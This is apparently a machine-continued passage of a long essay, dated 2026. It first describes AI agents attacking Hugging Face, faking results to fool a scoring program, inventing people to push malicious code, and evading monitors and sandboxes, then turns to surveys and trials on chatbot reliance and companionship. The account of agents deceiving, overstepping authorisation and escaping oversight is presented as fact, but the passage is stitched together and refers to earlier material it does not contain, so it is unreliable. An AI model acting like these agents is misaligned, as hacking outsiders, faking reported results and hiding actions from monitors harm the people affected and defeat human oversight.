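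Outsiders could not check this part of the account. Two METR researchers and the one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices, but their remit did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether it belonged to a wider pattern. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI also limited the dates they could examine. Almost everything they saw came from a single week in July. They could not question the research model because OpenAI had locked it away after the attack. METR has said that a full investigation of the causes could take weeks or months. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, such an investigation would have to establish whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would address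 the causes.

The three researchers could not read everything even from the week they examined. It included about 1,300 records of agents at work, many of them millions of words long, so the researchers used AI agents for most of the analysis. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The agents made mistakes that the researchers did not catch for some time, and METR could not rule out that the agents had lied.

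At least 96 of the records also contained results that the agents had faked while practising how to fool the scoring program. METR found only small and obvious fakes, and OpenAI says that no tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors rely on. These statements are compatible only if the monitors use different logs from the ones METR received, or look at parts the agents couldn't alter. Anyone who judges agents by their track record has to make sure that the agents can't edit it.

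### Nineteen actions in 122 runs

Nobody can calculate a useful failure rate from the Hugging Face attack. METR says only that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and even an exact count wouldn't be enough, because the agents recruited each other. Testing each agent alone would have missed this recruitment. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in.

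The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, set agents a hacking challenge 122 times, using seven models, and deliberately gave them access to the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI's security team noticed suspicious traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and shut everything down within about an hour. AISI has found no resulting harm.

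The actions occurred in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%, but the rate varied widely between models. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and the published figures imply that these came from 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none in their combined 44 runs. Most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and used the accounts and instructions it had left behind. The runs were therefore not independent, which makes the 8% figure less certain than it would be with 122 independent runs.

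We can learn almost nothing from this rate about ordinary use. Every run was a difficult hacking challenge, the developers' safety filters were off, and nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed without going beyond the task. AISI also can't say how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. An agent that sorts a company's invoices works under very different conditions, and its rate may be far lower. But companies run agents much more often than AISI does, and even a rate a thousand times lower would mean about 80 such runs in every million.

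The published incidents are also only those that somebody found and disclosed. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI did not admit its agents had broken into the system of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, until after the Hugging Face attack had become public. By late October, a review of past activity had led OpenAI to notify more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. The number of known incidents therefore depends partly on how thoroughly developers look for them, so a developer that looks more thoroughly will appear to have worse agents.

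### How much the tests exaggerate

Much of this record comes from badly designed tests, so it would be unfair to judge agents by it alone. OpenAI has since measured how often agents attack its infrastructure during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, giving the agents the instructions and software that customers get could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. That is OpenAI's own figure, but a large effect is plausible because the tests left out most of the restraints a model normally has.

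Bad design explains only part of this behavior. AISI's agents sometimes went out of bounds even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that in AISI's simulations, OpenAI's later model GPT-6 Astra sometimes attacked targets after being told that anything not listed was off limits.

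Impossible tasks are also common outside tests. A user who wants a weekend in Lisbon may set a price limit that no airline or hotel will accept, and a good agent would tell her so. In the earliest episode in OpenAI's account, an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet, a task unrelated to hacking. It couldn't open the linked documents it needed, so it tried to break into another system to get them.

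Supervised agents have meanwhile done impressive work. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, used them to port it (rewrite it for a different language or system). The port came to 535,496 lines in 11 days, or nearly 49,000 lines a day. Reading that much at one line a second would have taken Sumner more than 13 hours a day.

Sumner could hardly have approved each of the agents' steps, but a port is unusually easy to check by its results. The old program shows what the new one should do, so other programs can run both and compare them. If the new one is bad, the old one still exists. Sumner also knew the program better than almost anyone. The port is good evidence for delegating this kind of work, although one success doesn't give a failure rate, and some bugs take months to appear. It is much weaker evidence for letting an agent send emails or spend money, because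 there is no old version to compare with and the action can't be undone.

### OpenAI's pauses and the model it shelved

Developers know more about their agents than anyone else, so it is informative when they decide they don't know enough. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. *Path to Astra* adds that the company held back one large training run until 28 August, when stricter security requirements were in place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, explained that the company had always said it would act if it felt its models' abilities were outstripping its safety work.

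Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that days earlier, Anthropic had insisted its own safety measures were good enough for it not to slow down. Two companies with similar technology and many of the same worries had reached opposite conclusions within a week, so the evidence evidently left plenty of room for judgment. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei joined Altman in calling for a slower pace.

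OpenAI stopped again that month after one of its research models used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. It suspended training of its most capable models and any other use of them that involved tools. It then set teams of agents to break out of its test environments. The agents succeeded by finding previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI repaired before it resumed training on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's claim that the agents found no easy way to reach the internet while hiding from the company's monitors.

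On 22 October, METR and Redwood reported that an earlier review had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

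The repairs mostly limit what agents can reach and, like Alice's cap on Bob's losses, give no information about the agents' goals. Restricting access first is sensible because it is quicker than working out those goals, but it means that OpenAI resumed training before anyone outside the company had established why its models kept trying to get out.

During the September pause, OpenAI also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation", and also fell short in telling users what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor. It had also become better at finishing difficult jobs. Jain told the Wall Street Journal that it is hard to train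 an agent to push through obstacles while staying within its permitted scope, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*.

If that trade-off is real, users may have less reason to leave a more useful agent unsupervised. OpenAI does not know what made the model worse in this respect but plans to find out, and it is keeping the underlying model for later versions. Testing before release has limits, but the cancellation is a success for it. The cancellation is also more convincing than a reassurance would have been, because OpenAI gave up a product. But the company had other reasons to look careful, including a planned sale of shares to the public and an attempt by Florida's attorney general to stop it from training new models without independent oversight.

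### Making the developer prove its case

OpenAI has also proposed using safety cases. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular context. Safety cases come from industries where failures can kill many people, such as nuclear power. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already argued that AI developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

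A safety case starts from an overall claim and breaks it down until each part rests on evidence that someone can check. A developer might claim that an agent can't do serious harm during a test because it can't reach the internet, because monitors would stop it in time if it did, and because it wouldn't try to do harm. Each of these claims needs its own evidence, such as a failed attempt to break out or a count of how many planted attacks the monitors caught. A safety case also changes the burden of proof. Without one, a test tends to go ahead until somebody finds a reason to stop it, which is roughly what happened at OpenAI on 27 June.

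In a safety case for the July tests, the company would probably have claimed that the agents could not reach the internet or communicate with each other. Both claims were false, and stating them confidently could have made things worse. But a reviewer who asked in June for evidence of the second claim should have heard about the notes that agents had been leaving since May. The value of a safety case therefore depends heavily on whether the reviewer is independent and can see the company's records. The third claim, that the agent wouldn't try, is the hardest to support, because interpretability research can't yet establish it and models may behave better when they recognise a test.

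### The dispute over autonomous weapons

In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement. The department wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose.

Amodei explained the company's reasons in a public statement in February. He objected to autonomous weapons mainly because he thought the most capable AI systems were not yet reliable enough for them, and using them would put soldiers and civilians at risk. He also wrote that the necessary safeguards did not exist. He accepted that the weapons might one day be critical to national defence, and said Anthropic had offered to help the department make the systems more reliable.

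Weizenbaum would have objected to such weapons however accurate they were. Amodei's argument could in principle stop applying as the evidence improves, but that evidence would be very hard to get. Real battles are rare, the enemy tries to deceive the system, and exercises include few of the situations in which a soldier decides not to fire. By the rule of three, showing that a weapon very rarely attacks the wrong people would also take very many realistic trials without a mistake.

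The department answered that the law already limits what the armed forces may do, and that a supplier should not decide how the military uses what it buys. It then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. In September the Pentagon affirmed a ban on the company's Mythos model, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026).

The Pentagon has a point about authority, since voters can remove a government but not Anthropic's management. But that doesn't make the models more reliable, and Anthropic is better placed than the Pentagon to know how they fail. A government can overrule a manufacturer that says its product isn't ready for a particular use, but it would need its own evidence to show that the manufacturer is wrong.

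## How many people rely on chatbots, and how far this may grow

About half of American adults now use a chatbot, while few organisations test hacking agents or buy autonomous weapons. If a popular chatbot is wrong about a subject, it may mislead everyone who asks about that subject, so a single fault can do more harm when more people rely on the chatbot. The argument that people could gradually lose control of their societies also depends on the assumption that reliance on AI will keep spreading.

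Reliance is hard to measure. Companies count users and messages, which shows how much people use a chatbot but not whether they act on what it writes. Pollsters can ask people what they do with the answers, but the results depend on people's memory and honesty.

### What companies count

ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and more than 800 million in October 2025, according to figures Sam Altman presented on stage (Willison, 2025, *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog*). It had 500 million at the end of March 2025 and 700 million in August, according to Digital Watch's *ChatGPT reaches 800 million weekly users as OpenAI’s value hits $500 billion*. It reached 900 million in late February 2026. On 28 July, The Information reported that it was close to 1 billion, which OpenAI had meant to reach seven months earlier. OpenAI has since announced more than 1 billion active users, though the statement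 quoted by CTV News does not specify the period counted.

ChatGPT's growth has slowed. It gained about 300 million weekly users in the six months to October 2025, or 50 million a month. In the nearly ten months after that, it gained fewer than 200 million, or about 20 million a month. CTV News mentions stronger competition, so some people may be using another chatbot instead. Adding up each company's users wouldn't give the total for all chatbots, because many people use more than one.

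A weekly user is anyone who used the chatbot at least once that week, so someone who asked for one recipe counts the same as someone who talks to it every night. In July 2025, ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users sent about 18 billion messages a week, or about 26 each. The typical user probably sent fewer, because a small number of heavy users can raise the average a lot.

### What people write to ChatGPT

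Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, studied the messages themselves. Six of the seven researchers worked at OpenAI. They randomly sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to mid-2025 and picked one message from each. Software removed identifying details, and language models sorted the messages into categories, so no person read them.

In June 2025, 73% of ChatGPT messages were unrelated to paid work, up from 53% a year earlier. Messages for work more than tripled over that year, while other messages grew eightfold. The largest category was practical guidance, which covers personalised help such as tutoring or a runner's training plan. It made up around 29% of messages, according to the United Nations University's summary *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. The share of messages seeking information rose from 14%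 to 24%, while the share asking for help with writing fell from 36% to 24%.

The researchers also sorted ChatGPT messages by what the user wanted. In 49% of them, the user was asking for information or advice that could help with a decision. In 40%, the user wanted a task done, such as drafting an email. The remaining 11% expressed a view or a feeling without asking for anything. Requests for information or advice were growing faster than requests for tasks.

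Only 1.9% of messages were about relationships and personal reflection, and another 0.4% were games and role play. An earlier estimate had ranked therapy and companionship as the most common use of generative AI, but it was based on posts on sites such as Reddit and Quora, and people are presumably more likely to post about falling in love with a chatbot than about asking it to shorten a cover letter.

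At the volume of June 2025, 1.9% of ChatGPT messages comes to about 50 million a day. The share of people who send such messages could be higher than 1.9%. For example, if one user in ten talked to ChatGPT about personal matters in a fifth of their messages, and everyone sent the same number of messages, these would make up about 2% of the total.

The true share of personal talk may be higher, because Chatterji and colleagues excluded users who gave their age as under 18, users who had opted out of letting OpenAI train models on their messages, people who were not logged in, and deleted conversations. People have more reason to delete a conversation about an affair than one about a recipe. The study also covers only ChatGPT, not services such as Character.AI, where people go to talk to invented characters. In a similar count, Anthropic reported in June 2025 that just under 3% of conversations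 with its chatbot, Claude, had an emotional or psychological motive.

The topic of a message doesn't show why someone sent it. If a widower asks for a recipe every evening mainly because he wants somebody to talk to, his messages still count as requests for information or guidance. The logs also can't show whether he cooked the dish. OpenAI knows how many people ask ChatGPT about their symptoms, but not how many then cancel a doctor's appointment.

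### The 27% who use AI socially

Surveys can reach some of the people whom the logs leave out. In May 2026, Elon University surveyed Americans about what it calls AI companions. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026) reports that the polling firm YouGov screened 4,031 adult internet users and found 1,000 who had used a language model for a social, emotional or personal purpose in the past six months. When the results were weighted to match the population, this group made up 27% of adult internet users.

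The 27% is a broad measure because any of seven purposes qualified. These included romantic chat and seeking company when lonely, but also people using AI "to amuse or entertain themselves". Shimabukuro (2026) points out that asking ChatGPT for a limerick about your cat would be enough, and that the published results do not show how many people qualified through entertainment alone. Elon's news release, *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’*, nevertheless describes everyone in the 27% as having "significant emotional or social interactions" with AI.

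Of the 1,000 users, 38% had asked for advice on personal matters such as relationships or life choices. So at least 38% of the 27%, or about 10% of adult internet users, had some purpose other than entertainment. Half of the 1,000 agreed that they use AI to talk through personal problems or feelings, which would raise this minimum to 13 or 14%.

Elon's results also fit other polls better than the headline suggests. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a February survey in which the Pew Research Center asked 5,119 adults about each use separately. The table multiplies Elon's figures by 27% and compares them with the nearest figures in Pew's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*.

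| Purpose | Share of Elon's 1,000 users | Share of adult internet users | Pew's nearest figure, all adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 66% | 18% | 25% |
| Advice on personal matters | 38% | 10% | 10% (emotional support or advice) |
| Company when lonely | 20% | 5% | 4% (companionship) |

The results match partly by chance, because the questions differ and Elon asked only about the past six months. YouGov also uses people who signed up to answer surveys online, whereas Pew selects its panel at random, and people who sign up may be keener on new technology than other people. But both surveys suggest that about one in ten American adults turns to a chatbot for personal advice or emotional support, and about one in twenty for company.

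In results published by Elon's Imagining the Digital Future Center, 31% of the 1,000 consider their chatbot a friend, and another 15% say the relationship is "more complicated" than that. The 31% amounts to about 8% of adult internet users. But only 11% would rather talk to AI than to friends and family, while 59% prefer friends and family and 27% value both about equally.

Nearly half (46%) trust the information and advice they get from AI completely or a lot. This would be overreliance if they mostly asked about subjects chatbots handle badly, as in the film experiments, but it could be reasonable for simple questions about cooking or grammar. More worryingly, 35% said that their chatbot at times agrees with them too much. Users can allow for this when they notice it, but when the agreement is subtler, they may just think the chatbot gives good advice.

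People also seem to confide in AI despite doubts about privacy. Only 31% have a lot of or complete trust that their conversations are private, yet 39% have told AI things they would not tell other people.

### Which decisions people bring to AI

Elon also asked its 1,000 users what they had used AI to explore. Of these users, 67% had asked for advice on health, fitness or lifestyle, 41% had used AI for major financial questions, such as investments and big purchases, and 39% for career or education. Some had also used it for major family issues, such as whether to have children or where to live (31%), for legal matters (30%), or to explore who or what to vote for (11%).

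Elon's figures don't show how often these users simply did what the chatbot recommended. An earlier Pew survey, from June 2025, asked American adults what role AI should play in various tasks. About three quarters thought it should play at least a small role in forecasting the weather, and about 70% said the same of searching for financial crimes. But about two thirds wanted it to play no role in judging whether two people could fall in love, and nearly three quarters wanted none in advising people about their faith in God.

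The public seems to accept AI most readily when someone can check the result. A wrong weather forecast is obvious the next day, and an investigator can look into a suspicious payment before accusing anyone. But people's views on what AI should do only roughly predict how they use it. In Elon's survey, 26% of the companion users had used AI to explore their spiritual, religious or philosophical beliefs.

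In Pew Research Center's February 2026 survey, 20% of adults said they use chatbots for medical advice. The share was 27% among adults under 30 and 11% among those 65 and over, according to Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*. Older adults need the most medical care but are the least likely to ask a chatbot about it. If they start asking as often as young adults do now, chatbots will be advising more people who have several illnesses and take several drugs. Their record with young, mostly healthy users will be weak evidence of how well they advise these patients.

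49% of adults use chatbots, but only 13% use them for news. 60% read the AI summaries that search engines put above their results. At least 11% of adults therefore read AI summaries but say they don't use chatbots. Some of them may not think of this as using AI, so asking people only about chatbots underestimates how many rely on language models.

Teenagers use chatbots for many of the same things. Silberling (2026), in *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support*, summarises another Pew report. In that report, 57% of American teenagers had used chatbots to search for information, 54% for help with schoolwork, 16% for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. The 12% is close to the 10% for all adults and well below the 20% for adults under 30. Teenagers may be less willing to admit to using chatbots for support, or many of them may still have parents and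 school friends to turn to.

### The expert forecast

In the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, 339 experts from industry, universities and policy organisations regularly answer questions about the future of AI. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, report the panel's forecast of what share of American adults will say they use AI for companionship at least once a day. The starting point was 6%, from a July 2025 AP-NORC Center poll. The median expert predicted 10% by the end of 2027, 15% by the end of 2030 and 30% by the end of 2040.

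If the share grows at a constant rate from 2025 to 2030, and at another constant rate from 2030 to 2040, the yearly rates are

$$\left(\frac{15}{6}\right)^{1/5} - 1 \approx 20\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad \left(\frac{30}{15}\right)^{1/10} - 1 \approx 7\%$$

The share rises by 1.8 percentage points a year in the first period and by 1.5 in the second. The experts are in effect predicting that AI companions will gain about the same number of new daily users every year for fifteen years. The growth rate falls sharply mainly because the number of existing users gets larger.

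The panel's 6% and Elon's 27% are compatible because they measure different things. AP-NORC asked about daily use for companionship and let people decide what that meant. In the same poll, 16% had used AI for companionship at some point. Elon counted anyone who had used AI at least once in six months for any of its seven purposes. Only 36% of Elon's 1,000 users used a chatbot every day for anything, so by Elon's count, at most 36% of the 27%, or just under 10% of adult internet users, could have been using AI socially every day.

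AP-NORC's figures are harder to reconcile with Pew's. Pew found that only 4% of adults ever use chatbots for companionship, less than the 6% who had told AP-NORC seven months earlier that they did so every day. Pew's figure is probably lower because its survey listed emotional support separately, which 10% chose, rather than because use collapsed in that time. Together, the two uses account for at most 14% of adults, close to AP-NORC's 16%.

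The wording of a poll question could therefore affect the outcome of the forecast as much as any real change in use. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, will accept any credible national poll that asks about daily use for "companionship, emotional support, social interaction, or simulated relationships". A poll that mentions all four will probably find far more users than one that mentions only companionship. If the true starting point was 3% instead of 6%, reaching 15% by 2030 would require growth of about 38% a year.

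The 30% forecast seems bold compared with current use. In February 2026, 24% of American adults used chatbots daily for any purpose, according to Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily*. For 30% to use one daily for companionship, total daily use would have to grow a lot, and much of it would have to become social.

Some of the experts expected this growth to come from today's young people getting older, but that can't account for all of it. AP-NORC found that 25% of adults under 30 had ever used AI for companionship. If 25% of all adults had tried it, and six in sixteen of them used it daily, as in the whole population now, about 9% of adults would be daily users. The rest of the growth would have to come from people of all ages using AI for companionship more than young people do now.

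The experts disagreed widely. For 2040, a quarter gave a figure below 16%, another quarter gave one above 40%, and the top tenth expected more than 60%. The median answer from members of the public was 20%. Individual experts were also unsure of their own figures. A typical expert gave about a 50% chance that the share will fall between 15% and 45%. These forecasts are a useful record of what informed people expected, but they rule out very little.

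In mid-2026, the panel estimated how much American chatbot users would have to receive, on average, to give up access for a month. The median estimate was about $450, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. Some forecasters noted that a minority of heavy users would account for most of this average. Elon's results also suggest that attachment is uneven, since 24% of the companion users in its survey would greatly miss talking to AI about personal matters and 36% would not miss it at all.

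### What could make it grow

Chatbots are available at any hour, and most people carry one with them. Among Elon's companion users, 60% mainly use the chatbot on a phone, and 39% have used AI to pass the time when they were bored or doing something else, such as driving or cooking. Few people would have arranged to talk to a friend at those moments, so some of this use adds to human company instead of replacing it.

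People also become more likely to bring personal matters to a chatbot once they use it for other things. Chatterji and colleagues found that the share of messages unrelated to work had grown mainly because existing users changed how they used ChatGPT, and much less because new users behaved differently from earlier ones. For example, someone who first asks for help with a spreadsheet may later ask about a divorce. This is one of the best reasons to expect reliance on chatbots to grow, because it doesn't require new users.

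Human help is often scarce. Several of the panel's forecasters expected loneliness to increase demand, and one cited the US Surgeon General's 2023 warning that about half of American adults experience loneliness. One person in Elon's survey, isolated by poor health, described relying on AI for social needs. But if half of adults are lonely and only about 5% of internet users turn to AI when they are lonely, most lonely people either haven't thought of using it or don't want to. Forecasters who expect rapid growth have to assume that many of these people will change their minds.

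Price probably matters less than it seems, because most users pay nothing. OpenAI has reported more than 900 million weekly users and just over 50 million subscribers, so roughly 94% use the free version. Even so, Gottfried and colleagues found that 66% of upper-income Americans use chatbots, compared with 41% of lower-income Americans. Cheaper computing could still matter indirectly by letting companies give free users better models. OpenAI has also begun to show advertisements, and within six weeks the trial was earning money at a rate of more than $100 million a year. A company that sells advertising earns more if people stay longer, and 27% of companion users in Elon's survey already say their chatbot sometimes seems to want to keep them talking.

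Many people will encounter AI without looking for it, because Google and Microsoft have built their chatbots into phones, search pages and office software, and Meta has built its own into its messaging apps. ChatGPT was still the most popular chatbot among Elon's companion users, at 83%, but 64% had used Google's Gemini, 34% Microsoft's Copilot and 33% Meta AI. The spread of search summaries shows how quickly a default feature can reach people. In the film experiments, people who saw the AI's answer without asking for it almost stopped saying "I don't know", so making AI a default may increase overreliance as well as use.

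The evidence for voice is weaker. About a third of American adults own a smart speaker, and talking is easier than typing for someone with poor eyesight or stiff hands. But only 6% of Elon's companion users had used Alexa Plus, the version of Amazon's voice assistant that can hold a longer conversation. Alexa Plus was still fairly new, so the figure may rise quickly.

Memory could matter more for companions than for other chatbots. If a chatbot remembers the name of the widower's late wife and his quarrel with his son, he doesn't have to explain them again, and he would lose that by switching to a rival. Some users already personalise their chatbots. Among Elon's companion users, 28% had told the chatbot how to treat them and 19% had named it. Some forecasters on the panel expected personalised companions to become much more common. This is plausible, but researchers would have to compare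 similar people using chatbots with and without memory to find out how much it increases use.

### What could slow it

Gottfried and colleagues found that 40% of Americans think AI will have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, while 16% expect a positive one. About seven in ten think it will make their personal information less secure. But people can expect AI to harm society and still find chatbots useful. Adults under 30 are the most pessimistic age group, with 48% expecting a negative effect on society, yet 66% of them use chatbots, compared with 23% of people aged 65 and over.

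Lack of interest looks like a bigger obstacle. Of the adults who don't use chatbots, 60% gave this as a major reason. Only 5% said they were highly likely to start within a year, and another 16% said somewhat likely. If all of them started and no current user stopped, the share of adults using chatbots would rise from 49% to about 60%. People are not very good at predicting their own habits, and many of today's users might have given the same answers in 2023. But rapid growth in companion use over the next year or two would probably have to come mostly from people who already use chatbots.

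Bad experiences, or reports of them, could put those people off. Pew asked 3,488 adults in June 2026 whether chatbots help or hurt people who use them for support. For loneliness, 39% said they do more to hurt and 19% said they do more to help, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support*. For depression, the figures were 36% and 17%. Pew Research Center adds that 49% of adults under 30 thought chatbots hurt people who use them for loneliness. These are opinions about other people, not measurements of how companionship affects users, but they show that companion use carries some stigma, even in the age group that turns to chatbots most for emotional support.

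A few restrictions already exist. Since January 2026, California has required companies that offer companion chatbots to tell users that they are talking to a machine if they might reasonably think otherwise, and to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. Character.AI stopped offering open-ended conversations to users under 18 in November 2025. Such measures could make companions safer, or less appealing to teenagers, without reducing adult use much. A law that covered only specialised companion apps would miss most companion use, because just 8% of the companion users in Elon's survey had used Character.AI, and far more had used general chatbots like ChatGPT. It is difficult to restrict companionship in a general chatbot without also restricting requests for ordinary advice.

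Chatbot use may be nearing its limit in some groups. Gottfried and colleagues found that ChatGPT use rose over the past year in every age group except adults under 30, whose use was already high. One of the panel's forecasters suggested that the share of adults in therapy, about a quarter, might be the natural limit for AI companion use. That seems a poor comparison, since therapy costs money and requires an appointment, and many people who would never see a therapist like to chat.

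Another forecaster compared AI companions to Facebook, which about half of American adults used daily in 2021. Facebook had an advantage that chatbots lack, because each new member gave their friends a reason to join. A chatbot doesn't become better company when a user's neighbours have one too, but if those neighbours spend their time at home with chatbots, the user may have fewer people to talk to.

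## What companionship with chatbots does to people

A person who spends an evening with a chatbot may have given up an evening with friends, or may have had nobody to see. Researchers have tried to find out which is more common by giving people chatbots, taking them away from existing users, and questioning the same users a year apart.

### Five minutes a day for four weeks

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a joint trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot (such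 as distress at being without it) and problematic use, meaning compulsive use that harms the rest of a person's life.

On average, people became slightly less lonely over the four weeks and socialised slightly less. But everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so both changes might have happened without one, for example because of the season. The differences between the assigned groups were small. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones (a coefficient of 0.03) but less dependent on the chatbot (−0.06). Voice users were slightly less lonely than text users who spent as much time with the chatbot.

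That last comparison is weaker than it sounds, because matching people on time spent compares different sorts of people, which random assignment is supposed to prevent. People talked to the expressive voice for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, while text users typed for only 4.4. A text user who reached six minutes was therefore keener than most text users, while a voice user who did so was typical.

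The most worrying result is that people who spent more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after Fang and colleagues adjusted for where each person started. But the researchers assigned only the five-minute minimum, and participants chose whether to talk for longer. Someone whose partner moved out in the second week might have felt lonelier and talked to ChatGPT for longer because of the separation.

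This trial provides almost no evidence about people who spend whole evenings with a chatbot, because its heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes a day. To learn what heavy use does, researchers would have to assign some people to an hour a day and others to five minutes. Even then, a person who talks for an hour because a researcher asked her to may react differently from someone who can't stop.

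### Making a chatbot warmer

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether a chatbot's manner affects its users. They used a method from interpretability research to strengthen or weaken one pattern in a model's internal activity. At one extreme, the model joked, claimed feelings and showed a personal interest in the user, while at the other it was cold and formal. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked to one of five versions for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday. Another 1,506 had a single conversation and answered the same questions a month later.

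In the first session, people rated warm chatbots 11 points more engaging than cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the difference had fallen to 4 points. Yet users of the warm chatbots were more attached, reporting about 6 points more sadness when conversations ended. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people had begun to want the conversations more while liking them less, as happens in some addictions. They found no sign that a month of regular conversations improved people's psychological or social health.

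Six points is a modest difference. Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants knew they were about to lose access, and people may feel some regret at the end of any pleasant routine. The trial is better evidence that warmth increases attachment than that the attachment is harmful.

Kirk and colleagues also let some versions of the model use a person's earlier conversations. This made no detectable difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful people found it, which counts against the idea that memory will greatly increase companion use. But a month may be too short for a shared history to matter much.

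*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for three weeks. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and four weeks after the trial the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. A trial of this size can easily miss a small effect. But unlike the larger OpenAI and MIT trial, it had a comparison group that didn't use a chatbot.

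### A chatbot built for therapy

John McCarthy saw nothing wrong with a machine therapist if it cured people. Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and their co-authors tested one called Therabot in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*. They had trained it on example dialogues between therapists and patients. They recruited 210 adults who had symptoms of depression or anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. According to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025), 106 got the chatbot at once and 104 had to wait eight weeks for it.

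After four weeks, scores on a standard 0-to-27 depression questionnaire had fallen by 6.13 points among people using Therabot and by 2.63 points among those on the waiting list. The 3.5-point difference is large enough to matter to a patient, and symptoms were still lower in the Therabot group after eight weeks.

However, a waiting list makes almost any treatment look good. People on it know they are not getting treatment yet, and they may put off looking for other help. People using the chatbot expect to improve and have something to do every day. The 3.5 points therefore combine the effect of the therapy with the effects of hope and routine. Heinz and colleagues could have separated these effects only by giving the other group a different activity.

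Earlier trials did this to some extent. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, a review of 14 studies, describes a trial that compared students who used a therapy chatbot called Woebot for two weeks with students who received only information. Depression fell by about 0.44 standard deviations more in the Woebot group, but the groups did not differ clearly in anxiety. Across the 14 studies, depression consistently fell in the short term, while results for anxiety were mixed. *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care* also calls for trials with active comparison groups, and notes that the eating-disorder group in the Therabot trial was at risk but did not have an established disorder.

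Staff also supervised Therabot, stepping in 15 times over safety concerns, such as a participant's suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies. The trial therefore tested the chatbot and its human supervision together. Nobody reads the widower's nightly conversations, and his chatbot's developers may have trained it to be good company rather than to treat depression.

McCarthy would presumably be pleased with the result. Therabot's patients answered questions about their symptoms and satisfaction, so the result does not address Weizenbaum's fear that a machine's patients would come to see themselves as objects. Therabot's patients did report a bond with the program about as strong as the one patients report with human therapists.

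### Taking the chatbot away

Giving people a chatbot for a month shows little about those who have relied on one for years, so for *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) took chatbots away from regular users. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, then blocked more than thirty AI assistants on their computers. The block lasted two weeks for 306 randomly chosen people and one day for the other 319.

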